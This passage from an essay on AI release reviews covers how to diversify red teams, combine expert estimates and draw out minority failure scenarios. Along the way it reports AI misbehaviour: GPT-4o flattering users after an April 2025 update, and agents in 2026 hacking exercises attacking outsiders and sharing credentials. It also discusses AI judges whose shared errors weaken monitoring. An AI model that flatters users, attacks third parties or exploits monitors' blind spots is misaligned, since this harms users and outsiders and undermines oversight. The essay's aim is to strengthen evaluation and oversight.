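Programs written at different universities could still fail on the same inputs. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all 323. About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees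 also means they do. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were very similar, as expected under Eckhardt and Lee's model of shared difficulty.

The experiment annoyed supporters of the method, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and several of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students doing a class project, the program was small, and the testing and working methods were too loose. They also said their own experiments had produced different results.

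Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the critics had also used students. The critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and nobody at UCLA seemed to have tested for that. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since run a similar analysis on 20 programs from four universities and reached the same conclusion.

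The reply is convincing on independence. The complaint about size has more merit, since all these programs were small and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. They also never showed that extra versions are useless. The average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000 for single programs and 0.4 in 10,000 for majority-voting groups of three, but *Modelling software design diversity* points out that some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

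Part of the dispute bears on how to brief a red team. Knight and Leveson's main specification described only what the program should do. The specification in one UCLA experiment ran to 64 pages and included the algorithms, and they argue that this left the programmers little room to differ. A red team that receives a long list of scenarios to try has similarly little room. A short statement of what the model must never do gives the team more freedom to think of something the developer hasn't.

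The reply also cites an experiment in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. Knight and Leveson suggest that the people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as the people who write programs. If so, a developer's own engineers are likely to miss in testing whatever they forgot when they built the system.

### Methods that fail in different places

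Eckhardt and Lee's model draws every programmer from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, worked out what happens when teams use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty. Applied to red teams, let *a* be the chance that a team using method A misses a particular flaw, and *b* the chance that a team using method B misses it. Then, over all flaws,

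probability that both miss = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance of *a* and *b*.

The covariance is positive when the same flaws tend to be hard for both methods and negative when flaws that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. If both teams use the same method, *a* and *b* are equal and the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative. So only teams with different methods can be expected to both miss a flaw less often than they would if their misses were independent.

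*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment where this happened. Students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs. Twenty-seven read the code, and 36 tested the programs by running them and checking what they did. In the second program, 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers missed one fault, while 28% of the testers and 81% of the readers missed another. The table gives the share of that program's faults that different combinations of people would be expected to miss. The two rows with three people extend the researchers' calculation using their data.

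| People | Faults expected to remain |
|---|---|
| One reader | 44.0% |
| One tester | 49.3% |
| Two readers | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 17.9% |
| Three readers | 17.0% |
| Two readers and one tester | 8.9% |

If one reader and one tester had missed faults independently, 21.7% of the faults would have remained. The testers did worse than the readers on average, so a manager who ranked the students by individual score would have chosen three readers. But replacing the third reader with a tester would roughly halve the faults that remain.

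In the first program, the misses were slightly positively correlated, and the advantage was smaller. One reader and one tester would miss 19.9% of the faults, compared with 23.5% for two readers. The evidence is also limited to 16 faults, all of which either method could in principle detect. Combining the methods would not reveal a flaw that both always miss.

Using a different method can also make things worse. *Modelling software design diversity* describes how a second method may fail in different places from the first but so often that using the better method twice would be safer. In the opening example, the weaker candidate would have been the wrong choice if only four of its findings had been new.

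Different red teams might test an AI model by talking to it as a customer would, searching its training data, examining its internal activity, or letting a group of agents work unsupervised for days in a simulated company. Talking alone was not enough in Anthropic's auditing game. Another method is to test the equipment, which a network engineer with no knowledge of AI could do.

### Does diversity beat ability?

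The best-known argument for varied teams comes from Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their model, a problem solver starts with a possible solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. Another solver takes over from there, and the group stops when nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page use "diversity" to mean differences in how solvers represent a problem and search for answers. These need not involve differences in race, gender or age, as the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explains.

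Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another solver in the pool can improve on the result.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first.

Under these conditions, if the pool and the groups are large enough, a group drawn at random from the pool will outperform a group of the same size made up of the best individual solvers. Page later wrote that this was true in the way that 1 + 1 = 2 is.

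The mathematician Abigail Thompson disagreed sharply in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), where she explains the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six solvers. Rolling it 50 times will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six solvers, who together always reach the best solution. Rolling it 10,000 times and keeping the best 50 will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. The random group wins because it contains the best solver and the other five. Thompson also found that the theorem is false as Hong and Page state it, because it needs the further assumption that no two solutions are equally good.

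Hong and Page supported the theorem with a simulation in which ten randomly chosen search procedures beat the ten best of 6,840. Thompson reproduced the result. But when she built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the typical random group, so she credits randomness rather than diversity. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't reliably show when.

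Thompson is right that nobody should base hiring on this theorem. For red teaming, the second assumption is a worse problem than the ones she stresses. It requires that, for every flaw, someone in the pool can find it, so it assumes there is no shared blind spot. If everyone in the pool does share one, a randomly selected team will have it too.

Thompson's assumption of 50 clones is absurd for people but much more realistic for AI, because a developer can run 50 copies of its best automated red team. The copies won't behave identically, since a model's output is partly random, but they will share the model's gaps in knowledge about what to look for.

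A red team's value depends on which other teams the developer already has, so individual scores are not enough to choose by. Ability still matters a great deal. According to the research reviewed in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, variety tends to matter more when a group is estimating a quantity, and ability when the problem is technical and hard. Finding a way out of a sandbox is technical and hard, so a sensible developer would set a minimum standard of skill for that work and then, among the teams that meet it, choose the one whose findings overlap least with those of its existing teams.

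### What changes when the testers change

Red teams inside AI companies are not very varied. Majumdar and colleagues cite research finding that most employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. CSET adds that testers may not represent the ordinary users or skilled attackers they stand in for.

Personal background affects what testers notice, at least for some kinds of harm. In *STAR*, a 2024 study of red teaming by Weidinger and colleagues, raters who belonged to the group discussed in a model's answer were more sensitive to harm in it than other raters. A developer testing for insults, stereotypes or bad advice in Hindi therefore needs people who would recognise them. There is much less reason to think background would have helped with the failures of 2026, because evaluators of any nationality who believed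 the test machines were offline would have had no reason to check the connection.

Public exercises bring in many more people. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, about 2,200 participants held more than 17,000 conversations with eight models. They brought far more variety than any company's staff could, but the organisers had set 21 topics and each participant had only a short session. Everyone worked from the same brief, like the programmers with the 64-page specification. Such exercises are good for finding out how many different people can cause a known type of failure. To find new types, the organisers would have to leave some time free and reward people for reporting things that fit no topic.

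Companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while the reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some of its tests for made-up facts. The tests reward correct answers and penalise invented ones, and the refusals made the Claude models look careful but not very useful.

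The exchange changed the method of testing by putting each company's models through tests that someone else had designed. It would have been more informative if each company had also counted how many of the weaknesses it found were already known to the other, because that number shows whether outside testing is worth repeating. Two leading developers are also alike in some ways that matter. A year later, both failed to stop agents from attacking outsiders during hacking exercises. Neither set of tests in 2025 was designed to detect that, so the exchange isn't at fault for missing it, but a third company with the same habits probably wouldn't have tested for it either.

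### AI systems as red teamers and judges

AI has made it cheap to add testers. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) notes that people are experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, because language models now write code so cheaply. The idea dates from 1978 but was long too expensive for most uses. Red teams can also grow cheaply now, since a developer can start a thousand automated attackers in an afternoon. Whether the extra attackers add anything depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

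In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

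This matters if a developer has people review only the transcripts that AI judges disagree about. Suppose two judges sort transcripts into several categories of harm. If they chose the same wrong category for 60% of the transcripts they both got wrong, no person would review those transcripts.

A developer also needs to know how often one model errs when the other has, which the 60% figure does not measure. If two judges each miss 10% of harmful transcripts and their misses are independent, 1% of harmful transcripts will get past both. If the second judge misses half of what the first misses, 5% will. A developer can measure this overlap for its own judges by planting harmful transcripts among ordinary ones.

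Goel and colleagues reported in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. The first finding is a reason for concern about audits that rely on closely related models, such as Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.1. The second suggests that the problem will grow, since developers will want to use the most capable judges they have.

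In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) extend the worry to safety research done by AI agents. They argue that shared weights, data and training may make the agents' work more correlated than that of human researchers. They also argue that a safety assessment could be badly wrong even if each piece of evidence in it were sound, because whoever combined the pieces had treated them as more independent than they were. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the results of Kim and Goel lend it some support.

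Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make mistakes that no person would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so telling the model under test what the test is for. They consider such mistakes dangerous because human reviewers may not spot them. The same difference from human error is a reason to use people and AI systems together in a red team, since each may catch what the other overlooks. But training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people are worst at noticing. Human reviewers will therefore catch fewer of them than their record on human work would suggest.

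Using a judge from another developer is still worthwhile, because models from the same company share more errors. Changing what the judge sees may help more, as it did when Anthropic hid Mythos 5's reasoning from its monitor.

### When to stop adding teams

A practical way to decide how diverse a set of red teams should be is to keep adding teams until they stop finding enough new flaws to justify their cost. If a team costs $200,000 and the developer would pay $50,000 to learn about a serious flaw before release, the team has to find four new serious flaws to be worth hiring.

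| Team, in order of hiring | Serious flaws found | New ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security specialists | 20 | 20 |
| 2. More security specialists | 18 | 3 |
| 3. Automated attacker | 15 | 7 |
| 4. Specialists in chemistry and biology | 9 | 6 |
| 5. Automated attacker built on another company's model | 14 | 2 |
| 6. Team running week-long tasks with many agents | 5 | 1 |

When a team adds fewer than four new flaws, the developer stops hiring teams that use its method and tries a different one. When two teams in a row with different methods both fall short, it stops hiring teams altogether. Under this rule, the developer would stop hiring security specialists after Team 2, which found 18 flaws but fewer than four new ones, and would stop hiring any teams after Team 6.

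Stopping after the first poor result would have been a mistake, because Teams 3 and 4 then found 13 more flaws. Littlewood and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that repeated use of one method brings diminishing returns, since the flaws that remain are increasingly the ones it is bad at finding. They also show that a developer with no preference between several methods or their combinations should spread its effort over them as evenly as it can.

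A single flaw that would let agents break into a hospital is worth far more than $50,000, so if Team 6 found one, the developer should hire another team like it. The number of new flaws credited to each team also depends on the order of hiring. Team 2 would have had 18 if it had gone first, so a developer deciding which teams to keep should compare the flaws that each team alone found. It should restart the count when a model gains a major new ability or a new use. The table leaves out any flaw that all six teams missed, so two poor results in a row don't show that no flaws remain. The developer may therefore do better to spend the money for a seventh team on isolating the test machines.

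Finding a different red team can be hard as well as expensive, because some subjects have few qualified people and the same ones may work for several developers. A developer that hires a new firm may get the same chemists it had last year, or the same test environments, as several of Irregular's customers discovered.

Each extra team also adds people who know about an unreleased model and its unfixed weaknesses. CSET accepts that companies have good reasons to keep their testing methods private, but participants in its workshop wanted more openness. Secrecy makes it hard for a developer to tell whether a prospective team's methods differ from those it already uses. The developer could ask prospective teams for a confidential description of their methods before showing them anything.

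Keeping teams apart protects the differences between them, but it also limits useful communication. *Modelling software design diversity* reports that Boeing decided against using several versions of the flight software on its 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which helps to catch mistakes in the requirements. Red teams can get most of both benefits by working separately at first and then meeting to share their findings. The meeting should be small. *The more the merrier?* finds that large groups may do worse on complex problems where it is hard to demonstrate that an answer is right, and deciding what a strange transcript means is often that kind of problem.

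False alarms are the problem most likely to defeat the exercise. Real flaws turn up on several teams' lists, but false alarms are more often unique to one team, so the share of new reports that are wrong rises as teams are added. Team 5 reported 14 real flaws, 12 of which the developer already knew about. If the team had also sent in ten false alarms, ten of its 12 new reports would have been wrong.

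Acting only on flaws that at least two teams report would discard the findings that only one team makes, which are the reason for hiring different teams. Littlewood and Miller's advice to spread effort across methods also may not hold under such a rule, because it applies to systems in which one success is enough. They found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two successes out of three. It is better to have someone try to reproduce each serious report, however many teams made it, and to include that person's time in the price of the team.

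## Drawing out scenarios that only a few people hold

A panel of evaluators may already include someone who has thought of the failure that will surprise everyone else. A **minority scenario** is a possible failure that only one or a few members of a group consider plausible. Ordinary meetings are bad at bringing out such scenarios, partly because experts don't notice what a list of risks omits, and partly because groups mostly discuss what all their members already know.

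### What a list leaves out

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that won't start. It had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated what share of starting failures belonged to each branch. Other students saw a version with three of the six main branches missing. All the students read a warning that the main branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

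If people shown an incomplete tree noticed what was missing, they would add its share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) compares the share they gave that category with the share they should have given it, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

| Who answered | Missing branches | Share given to "other" | Share it should have had |
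|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | None | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | None | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That description is a little harsh, because with the same three branches missing, the students moved about 6 of the 39 missing percentage points to "other", while the mechanics moved about 16 of 38. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who know more about a subject are less biased by omissions but still don't fully correct for them.

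The instructions called the listed branches "major", so a student who knew little about cars could reasonably have given them extra weight. Mechanics had much less reason to trust the diagram over their own experience. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, counting all causes. A short list of risks can therefore hide particular failures and also make the whole release look safer.

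A reviewer who gives experts a checklist and then asks "anything else?" will probably get too few answers and too low a probability for the catch-all category. This is another reason to collect open answers before showing the checklist, as when recording forecasts.

### Why groups discuss what everyone knows

A group can also have all the facts it needs and never put them together. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every student read everything. In the rest, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two students read the same good ones. Each of these groups still had every fact among its members, and the researchers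 had told the students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

Candidate A won in 83% of the groups whose members had read everything, but in only 18% of those that had to pool their facts. Discussion didn't help the groups with scattered facts, as the share of students who preferred A fell from 25% to 20% in one version of the experiment and from 21% to 17% in the other. Afterwards, these students remembered more of the good points of the candidate their group chose, but not significantly more of the bad points that other members could have told them about.

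In 25 of the 56 groups, three members started out preferring one candidate and the fourth preferred another, and the fourth member's choice never won. Some of those members preferred a weaker candidate, so their groups were sometimes right to overrule them. But all seven groups that chose A despite having scattered facts had at least two supporters of A from the start. Seven groups are too few to prove that an ally makes the difference, but they are a good reason to find out privately, before the discussion begins, whether anyone agrees with a dissenter.

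In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined the results of 65 studies of this kind. Groups whose facts were scattered among members were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all knew everything. Decision quality depended more on how many of the private facts were mentioned than on how much of the discussion was about them. In Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), groups of three chose between two professors, and only the amount of private information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A chair therefore needn't stop people repeating what everyone knows, provided each private fact is mentioned at least once.

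These experiments probably exaggerate how much groups lose by failing to share, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the hidden ones pointed to the right answer. Information that only one AI evaluator has may be irrelevant or wrong, but the group can't find that out until the evaluator mentions it.

### How an average hides a dissenter

A group can also lose a minority scenario after someone reports it. Suppose twelve experts estimate the chance that agents in an upcoming test will attack an outside company. Eleven say 0.1% and one says 20%.

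| Method of combining | Result | When it is defensible |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | Extreme answers are probably mistakes |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.16% | Everyone is weighing similar evidence, with some random error |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.8% | One expert has the right picture, and any of the twelve could be that expert |

Using the median protects the result from errors such as someone misreading the question or typing 20 instead of 0.2. But the median would still be 0.1% if the dissenter had said 99%, or if five of the twelve had said 20%.

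To calculate the geometric mean of odds, the reviewer converts each probability *p* to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the twelve odds together, takes the twelfth root and converts the answer back to a probability. One advantage is that if all the experts then learn the same fact and multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratio, the combined odds change by that ratio too. A drawback is that the result depends heavily on how small the low estimates are. If the eleven had said 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the result would have fallen about eightfold, to 0.02%, while the arithmetic mean would have hardly changed.

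People don't judge tiny probabilities well enough to justify giving that difference so much influence. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people said which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they were right 81% of the time. Another group heard a 20-minute lecture on probability first and were right 84% of the time at those odds. The questions had only two possible answers, so these error rates don't apply directly to rare failures of AI models, but they are a reason not to take "one in a thousand" literally.

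The arithmetic mean is the best of the three when the experts disagree about a fact that one of them may know, such as whether a test machine has an open connection. If the reviewer thinks each expert has a one-in-twelve chance of being right, the arithmetic mean is the probability of an attack. She can change the weights. If the eleven all took their figure from the same risk assessment, she might treat them as one opinion, which gives about 10%. If the dissenter says 20% before every test and nothing ever happens, she might give him only a one-in-fifty chance of being right, which gives about 0.5%.

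Suppose a safeguard is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 1%. The developer would buy it if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used either of the others, so whoever chose the formula would have made the decision, perhaps without knowing it. Asking the dissenter why she said 20% is much better. If she has seen agents use each other's credentials in an earlier run, an engineer can check the logs in an afternoon. Once everyone knows the result, their estimates will probably be closer together and the choice of formula will matter less.

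Whichever formula the reviewer uses, she should record the dissenter's estimate and reasons beside the combined figure. An engineer can't design a test from a figure like 1.8% without the reasons behind it. If the attack happens, a later reviewer who finds only a median of 0.1% will wrongly conclude that it surprised everybody.

### Writing lists before anyone speaks

The simplest way to collect minority scenarios is to have people write them down privately and hand them in before any discussion. Each evaluator reads a description of the model and how people will use it, then spends about twenty minutes listing possible failures. The organiser also asks for facts that colleagues may not know, including anything odd the evaluator has seen recently but not reported widely.

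*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 research review, says that people who try to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know. Writing separately also saves time. In experiments published in 1987, Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe found that people who brainstormed alone produced more ideas in total than people who brainstormed together, largely because only one person in a group can talk at a time.

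The question about recent oddities may be the most valuable part of the exercise. If the organiser had invited the OpenAI team that saw agents using a message board in late May 2026, someone on that team could have answered it in one line.

### The premortem and its 30 per cent

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. After a briefing on the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone privately writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until all of them are recorded, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

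Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but this overstates the 1989 study he cited, by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. As *The premortem* points out, people in that study produced about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened, but the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons, so the extra ones may have been bad.

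A 2016 experiment described in *The premortem* is better evidence for the method than the famous figure. Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to give a torpedo a new kind of fuse. Premortem teams found more risks that expert judges rated both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did. The plan came from a real case, so the judges could also check for serious problems that the original planners had missed, and the premortem teams found more of those too. The experiment tested only one scenario, but finding failures that had surprised earlier experts is what a release review needs to do.

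In an earlier experiment, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan by about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan is bad, so this result is weaker evidence on whether premortems find real problems. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems conducted over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly recommended the method. That recommendation calls for some caution because the reviewers were assessing a practice the site already favoured.

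According to *Problems with Premortems* (2021), people doing premortems tend to blame the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, rather than on their own skill or effort. AI evaluators might write "a brilliant attacker got past the safeguards" when the more likely explanation is "we never checked the firewall". The organiser can reduce this bias by requiring each person to give at least one cause from their own team's decisions.

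Even a productive premortem may change little. Roose, Lehman and Veinott studied ten teams starting year-long projects (*Premortems in Game Development Teams*, 2023). On average, each team found 17.8 reasons its game might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent those failures. Many of the reasons concerned the complexity of the games, but surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

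Another way to challenge a group is to assign someone to argue against its preferred decision. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment that, like the one by Stasser and Titus, scattered facts among group members. Groups with this kind of devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the problem freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden facts are harder to uncover.

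Real disagreement seems to work better than assigned disagreement. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who faced a dissenter who really held a minority view produced more and better solutions than people who faced an assigned devil's advocate. A likely reason is that people can dismiss an advocate's arguments as part of the role, whereas a colleague who really disagrees may know something they don't.

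The two findings are consistent if an assigned advocate is better than no opposition but worse than a real opponent. The reviewer should therefore first look for real dissenters in the private lists, and appoint an advocate only for questions on which nobody disagrees. An advocate can question the reasoning behind a shared belief but can't reveal facts they don't know.

Real dissenters need some protection too. The chair can read out the minority scenario without naming its author, and ask the others what evidence would make it plausible before they say why they think it's wrong. Authors who want to argue their own case should still be free to do so.

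### Delphi rounds that keep the outliers

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, replaces the meeting with several rounds of anonymous written answers. For rare failures, the rounds might go like this:

1. Each expert privately gives a probability and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser sends everyone the full set of estimates and reasons, without names.
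3. Each expert answers again, and anyone who changes an estimate by more than a factor of three says which fact or argument changed it.
4. The organiser repeats the process until no new reasons appear, then reports the final range and any minority scenario that nobody has rebutted.

Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence on Delphi in 1999. Delphi was more accurate than a simple combination of separate opinions in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, again with two ties. These comparisons concern general accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence that Delphi preserves a correct warning about a rare event.

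Delphi can also suppress such warnings. Organisers often send back only the median and stop when the answers have converged, but experts can converge because they've learned something or because they don't want to be the odd one out. If a dissenter lowers their estimate from 20% to 1% after seeing that everyone else said 0.1%, the group is closer to agreement but may have lost its only warning. Asking for the reason behind each large change helps organisers tell why the expert moved. Keeping the first-round answers lets them recover the warning if the reason turns out to be weak.

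### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017, Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a way to find an informed minority. They ask people what the right answer is and what share of the group will give each answer. The method then chooses the answer that is more popular than the group predicted.

Suppose twenty evaluators must say whether agents on a test machine can reach the public internet. Six have seen the settings of a shared server and answer yes. The other fourteen answer no and expect almost everyone to agree, so they predict that 5% will say yes. The six know that few colleagues have seen the settings, so they predict 20%. The average prediction is (14 × 5% + 6 × 20%)/20, or 9.5%. Since 30% actually say yes, that answer is "surprisingly popular", and the method selects it even though it lost the vote by fourteen to six.

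The method works here because the six know both the true answer and that most of their colleagues believe otherwise. If the six had assumed that nearly everyone had seen the settings, and so had predicted 90%, the average prediction would have been 30.5%. "Yes" would then have been slightly less popular than predicted, and the method would have chosen "no".

Prelec and his colleagues tested the method on questions about subjects such as US state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Using it led to about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. All these questions had definite answers that the researchers could check, so the method is better suited to questions about how somebody has set up a machine than to questions about what a model will do next year.

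On a small panel, one person can make an answer surprisingly popular. Suppose eleven of twelve experts say no and predict that 2% will say yes. The twelfth says yes and also expects few others to agree. "Yes" then gets about 8% of the votes, more than the panel predicted, whether or not the twelfth expert knows something the others don't. Reviewers should therefore treat a surprisingly popular answer as a reason to check the facts, not as a verdict. The method also can't reveal a failure that nobody asked the panel about.

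### When the testers were uneasy about GPT-4o

Getting people to speak up helps only if the organisation has a rule for acting on what they say. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company finished the release on a Friday, realised by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

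OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some of the company's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But most of the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it despite the testers' concerns, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

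The testers hadn't predicted the failure in any detail. OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style. The company had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o as a risk for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. On the foresight grades, the general risk was therefore "expected but not tested", and the testers had seen signs of sycophancy without recognising them.

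The good results from users should have counted for very little against the testers' unease, because people often like flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and the trial with users relied partly on the same kind of rating. Suppose that one update in ten is sycophantic, that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 15% of sound ones, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones do well in a trial with users. The testers' warning raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 31%. A good trial then raises it slightly further, to about 33%, assuming that the two signals are independent for each type of update.

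Those figures are invented, and OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel uneasy about nearly all of them, and any uneasy tester could block a release, people would soon look for ways around the rule. OpenAI now promises to block releases based on qualitative signals even when user trials look good. This is a real improvement, but the published commitment doesn't specify how strong a signal has to be or who decides.

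A modest rule could work. If two testers were uneasy, or one could show a worrying example, the release would wait up to two days while someone outside the release team tested for the suspected problem. A good score on a metric would count against the warning only if the score would probably have been worse had the warning been right. Anyone who released the model with a warning still open would have to explain why in writing. Two days might not have been long enough to identify sycophancy, since OpenAI needed about that long even with a vast number of users, but the testers' unease would at least have led to a test designed to explain it.

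### Sorting the scenarios

An obvious objection is that this will overwhelm reviewers with remote possibilities. If each of twelve evaluators lists fifteen failures, the reviewer has 180 to read, and perhaps 60 remain after she merges duplicates. Most will never happen. Testing them all could take time and money that the developer should spend on well-known dangers, and evaluators who see their warnings go unread will stop writing them.

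The objection is a good argument against testing every scenario, but collecting them takes little effort and the reviewer can sort them quickly. For each one, she needs to know how bad the failure would be, how much work it would take to test for, and whether the person who proposed it has given a reason that someone could check.

| Scenario | What to do |
|---|---|
| A test would take less than an hour | Run it, however unlikely the failure seems |
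| Severe, with a reason someone can check | Check the reason, then test before release, add a safeguard, or have a named manager explain in writing why not |
| Severe, without such a reason | Ask the author once for more detail, and look for a general safeguard that would cover it |
| Minor and expensive to test | Keep it on record and watch for it after release |

Cheap tests come first because they make arguments about probability unnecessary. Suppose the attack that the twelve experts considered would cost $5 million, and a test has a 50% chance of revealing the danger in time to prevent it. The test is worth up to $2,500 if the chance of an attack is 0.1%, about $4,000 if it is 0.16%, and about $44,000 if it is 1.8%. A $2,000 test is worth running on any of these estimates. Whether a $20,000 test is worth running depends on how much weight the dissenter deserves, so it makes sense to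 examine her reasons first. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, someone could have checked the internet connection without a panel first agreeing on the risk.

Requiring a reason also stops people from getting any test they like by imagining a large enough disaster. An engineer can't check "The model might cause a war", but she can start with "Agents share one set of credentials on the package server, so one of them could leave instructions for the rest", even if the person who proposed it thinks it is unlikely. The rule will sometimes fail because an evaluator can have a sound instinct and be unable to explain it. General safeguards are the best protection in those cases, and several vague warnings about the same part of a system are themselves a reason to look at it more closely.

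### A half-day session for a release review

A developer can combine these methods in about four hours. The developer should invite people who run the tests, people who respond to alerts, and at least one outsider chosen because they see things the others don't. The day before, everyone receives a description of the model and the planned release, but not the existing list of risks.

| Time | What happens | What goes on record |
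|---|---|---|
| 0:00–0:25 | Everyone privately lists failures and facts that others may not know | Individual lists |
| 0:25–0:50 | Premortem: six months after release, the model has caused serious harm, and everyone writes down why | More causes, including at least one in each person's own team |
| 0:50–1:20 | The chair reads out the items without names and merges duplicates, then shows the existing list of risks | One combined list, with the wording of unusual items intact |
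| 1:20–1:45 | Everyone privately estimates the main risks, answers factual questions about the set-up and predicts how colleagues will answer | First estimates and surprisingly popular answers |
| 1:45–2:00 | Break, while the organiser finds the widest disagreements | Topics for discussion |
| 2:00–2:50 | The group discusses those topics, starting with the minority's reasons, and an advocate challenges any important belief that nobody disputes | Evidence that would settle each disagreement |
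| 2:50–3:10 | Everyone privately estimates again and explains large changes | Final range and minority scenarios |
| 3:10–3:50 | The group sorts the scenarios | Tests, safeguards and items to watch |
| 3:50–4:00 | The chair assigns each action to someone | Names, deadlines and conditions for holding the release |

The order matters more than the exact timings. The private lists have to come before the developer's list, and the first estimates before the discussion. In Klein's premortem, the project manager reads out the first reason. Here the chair reads everything, because a junior evaluator may hesitate to contradict a manager who has just spoken. The chair should not be responsible for meeting the release date.

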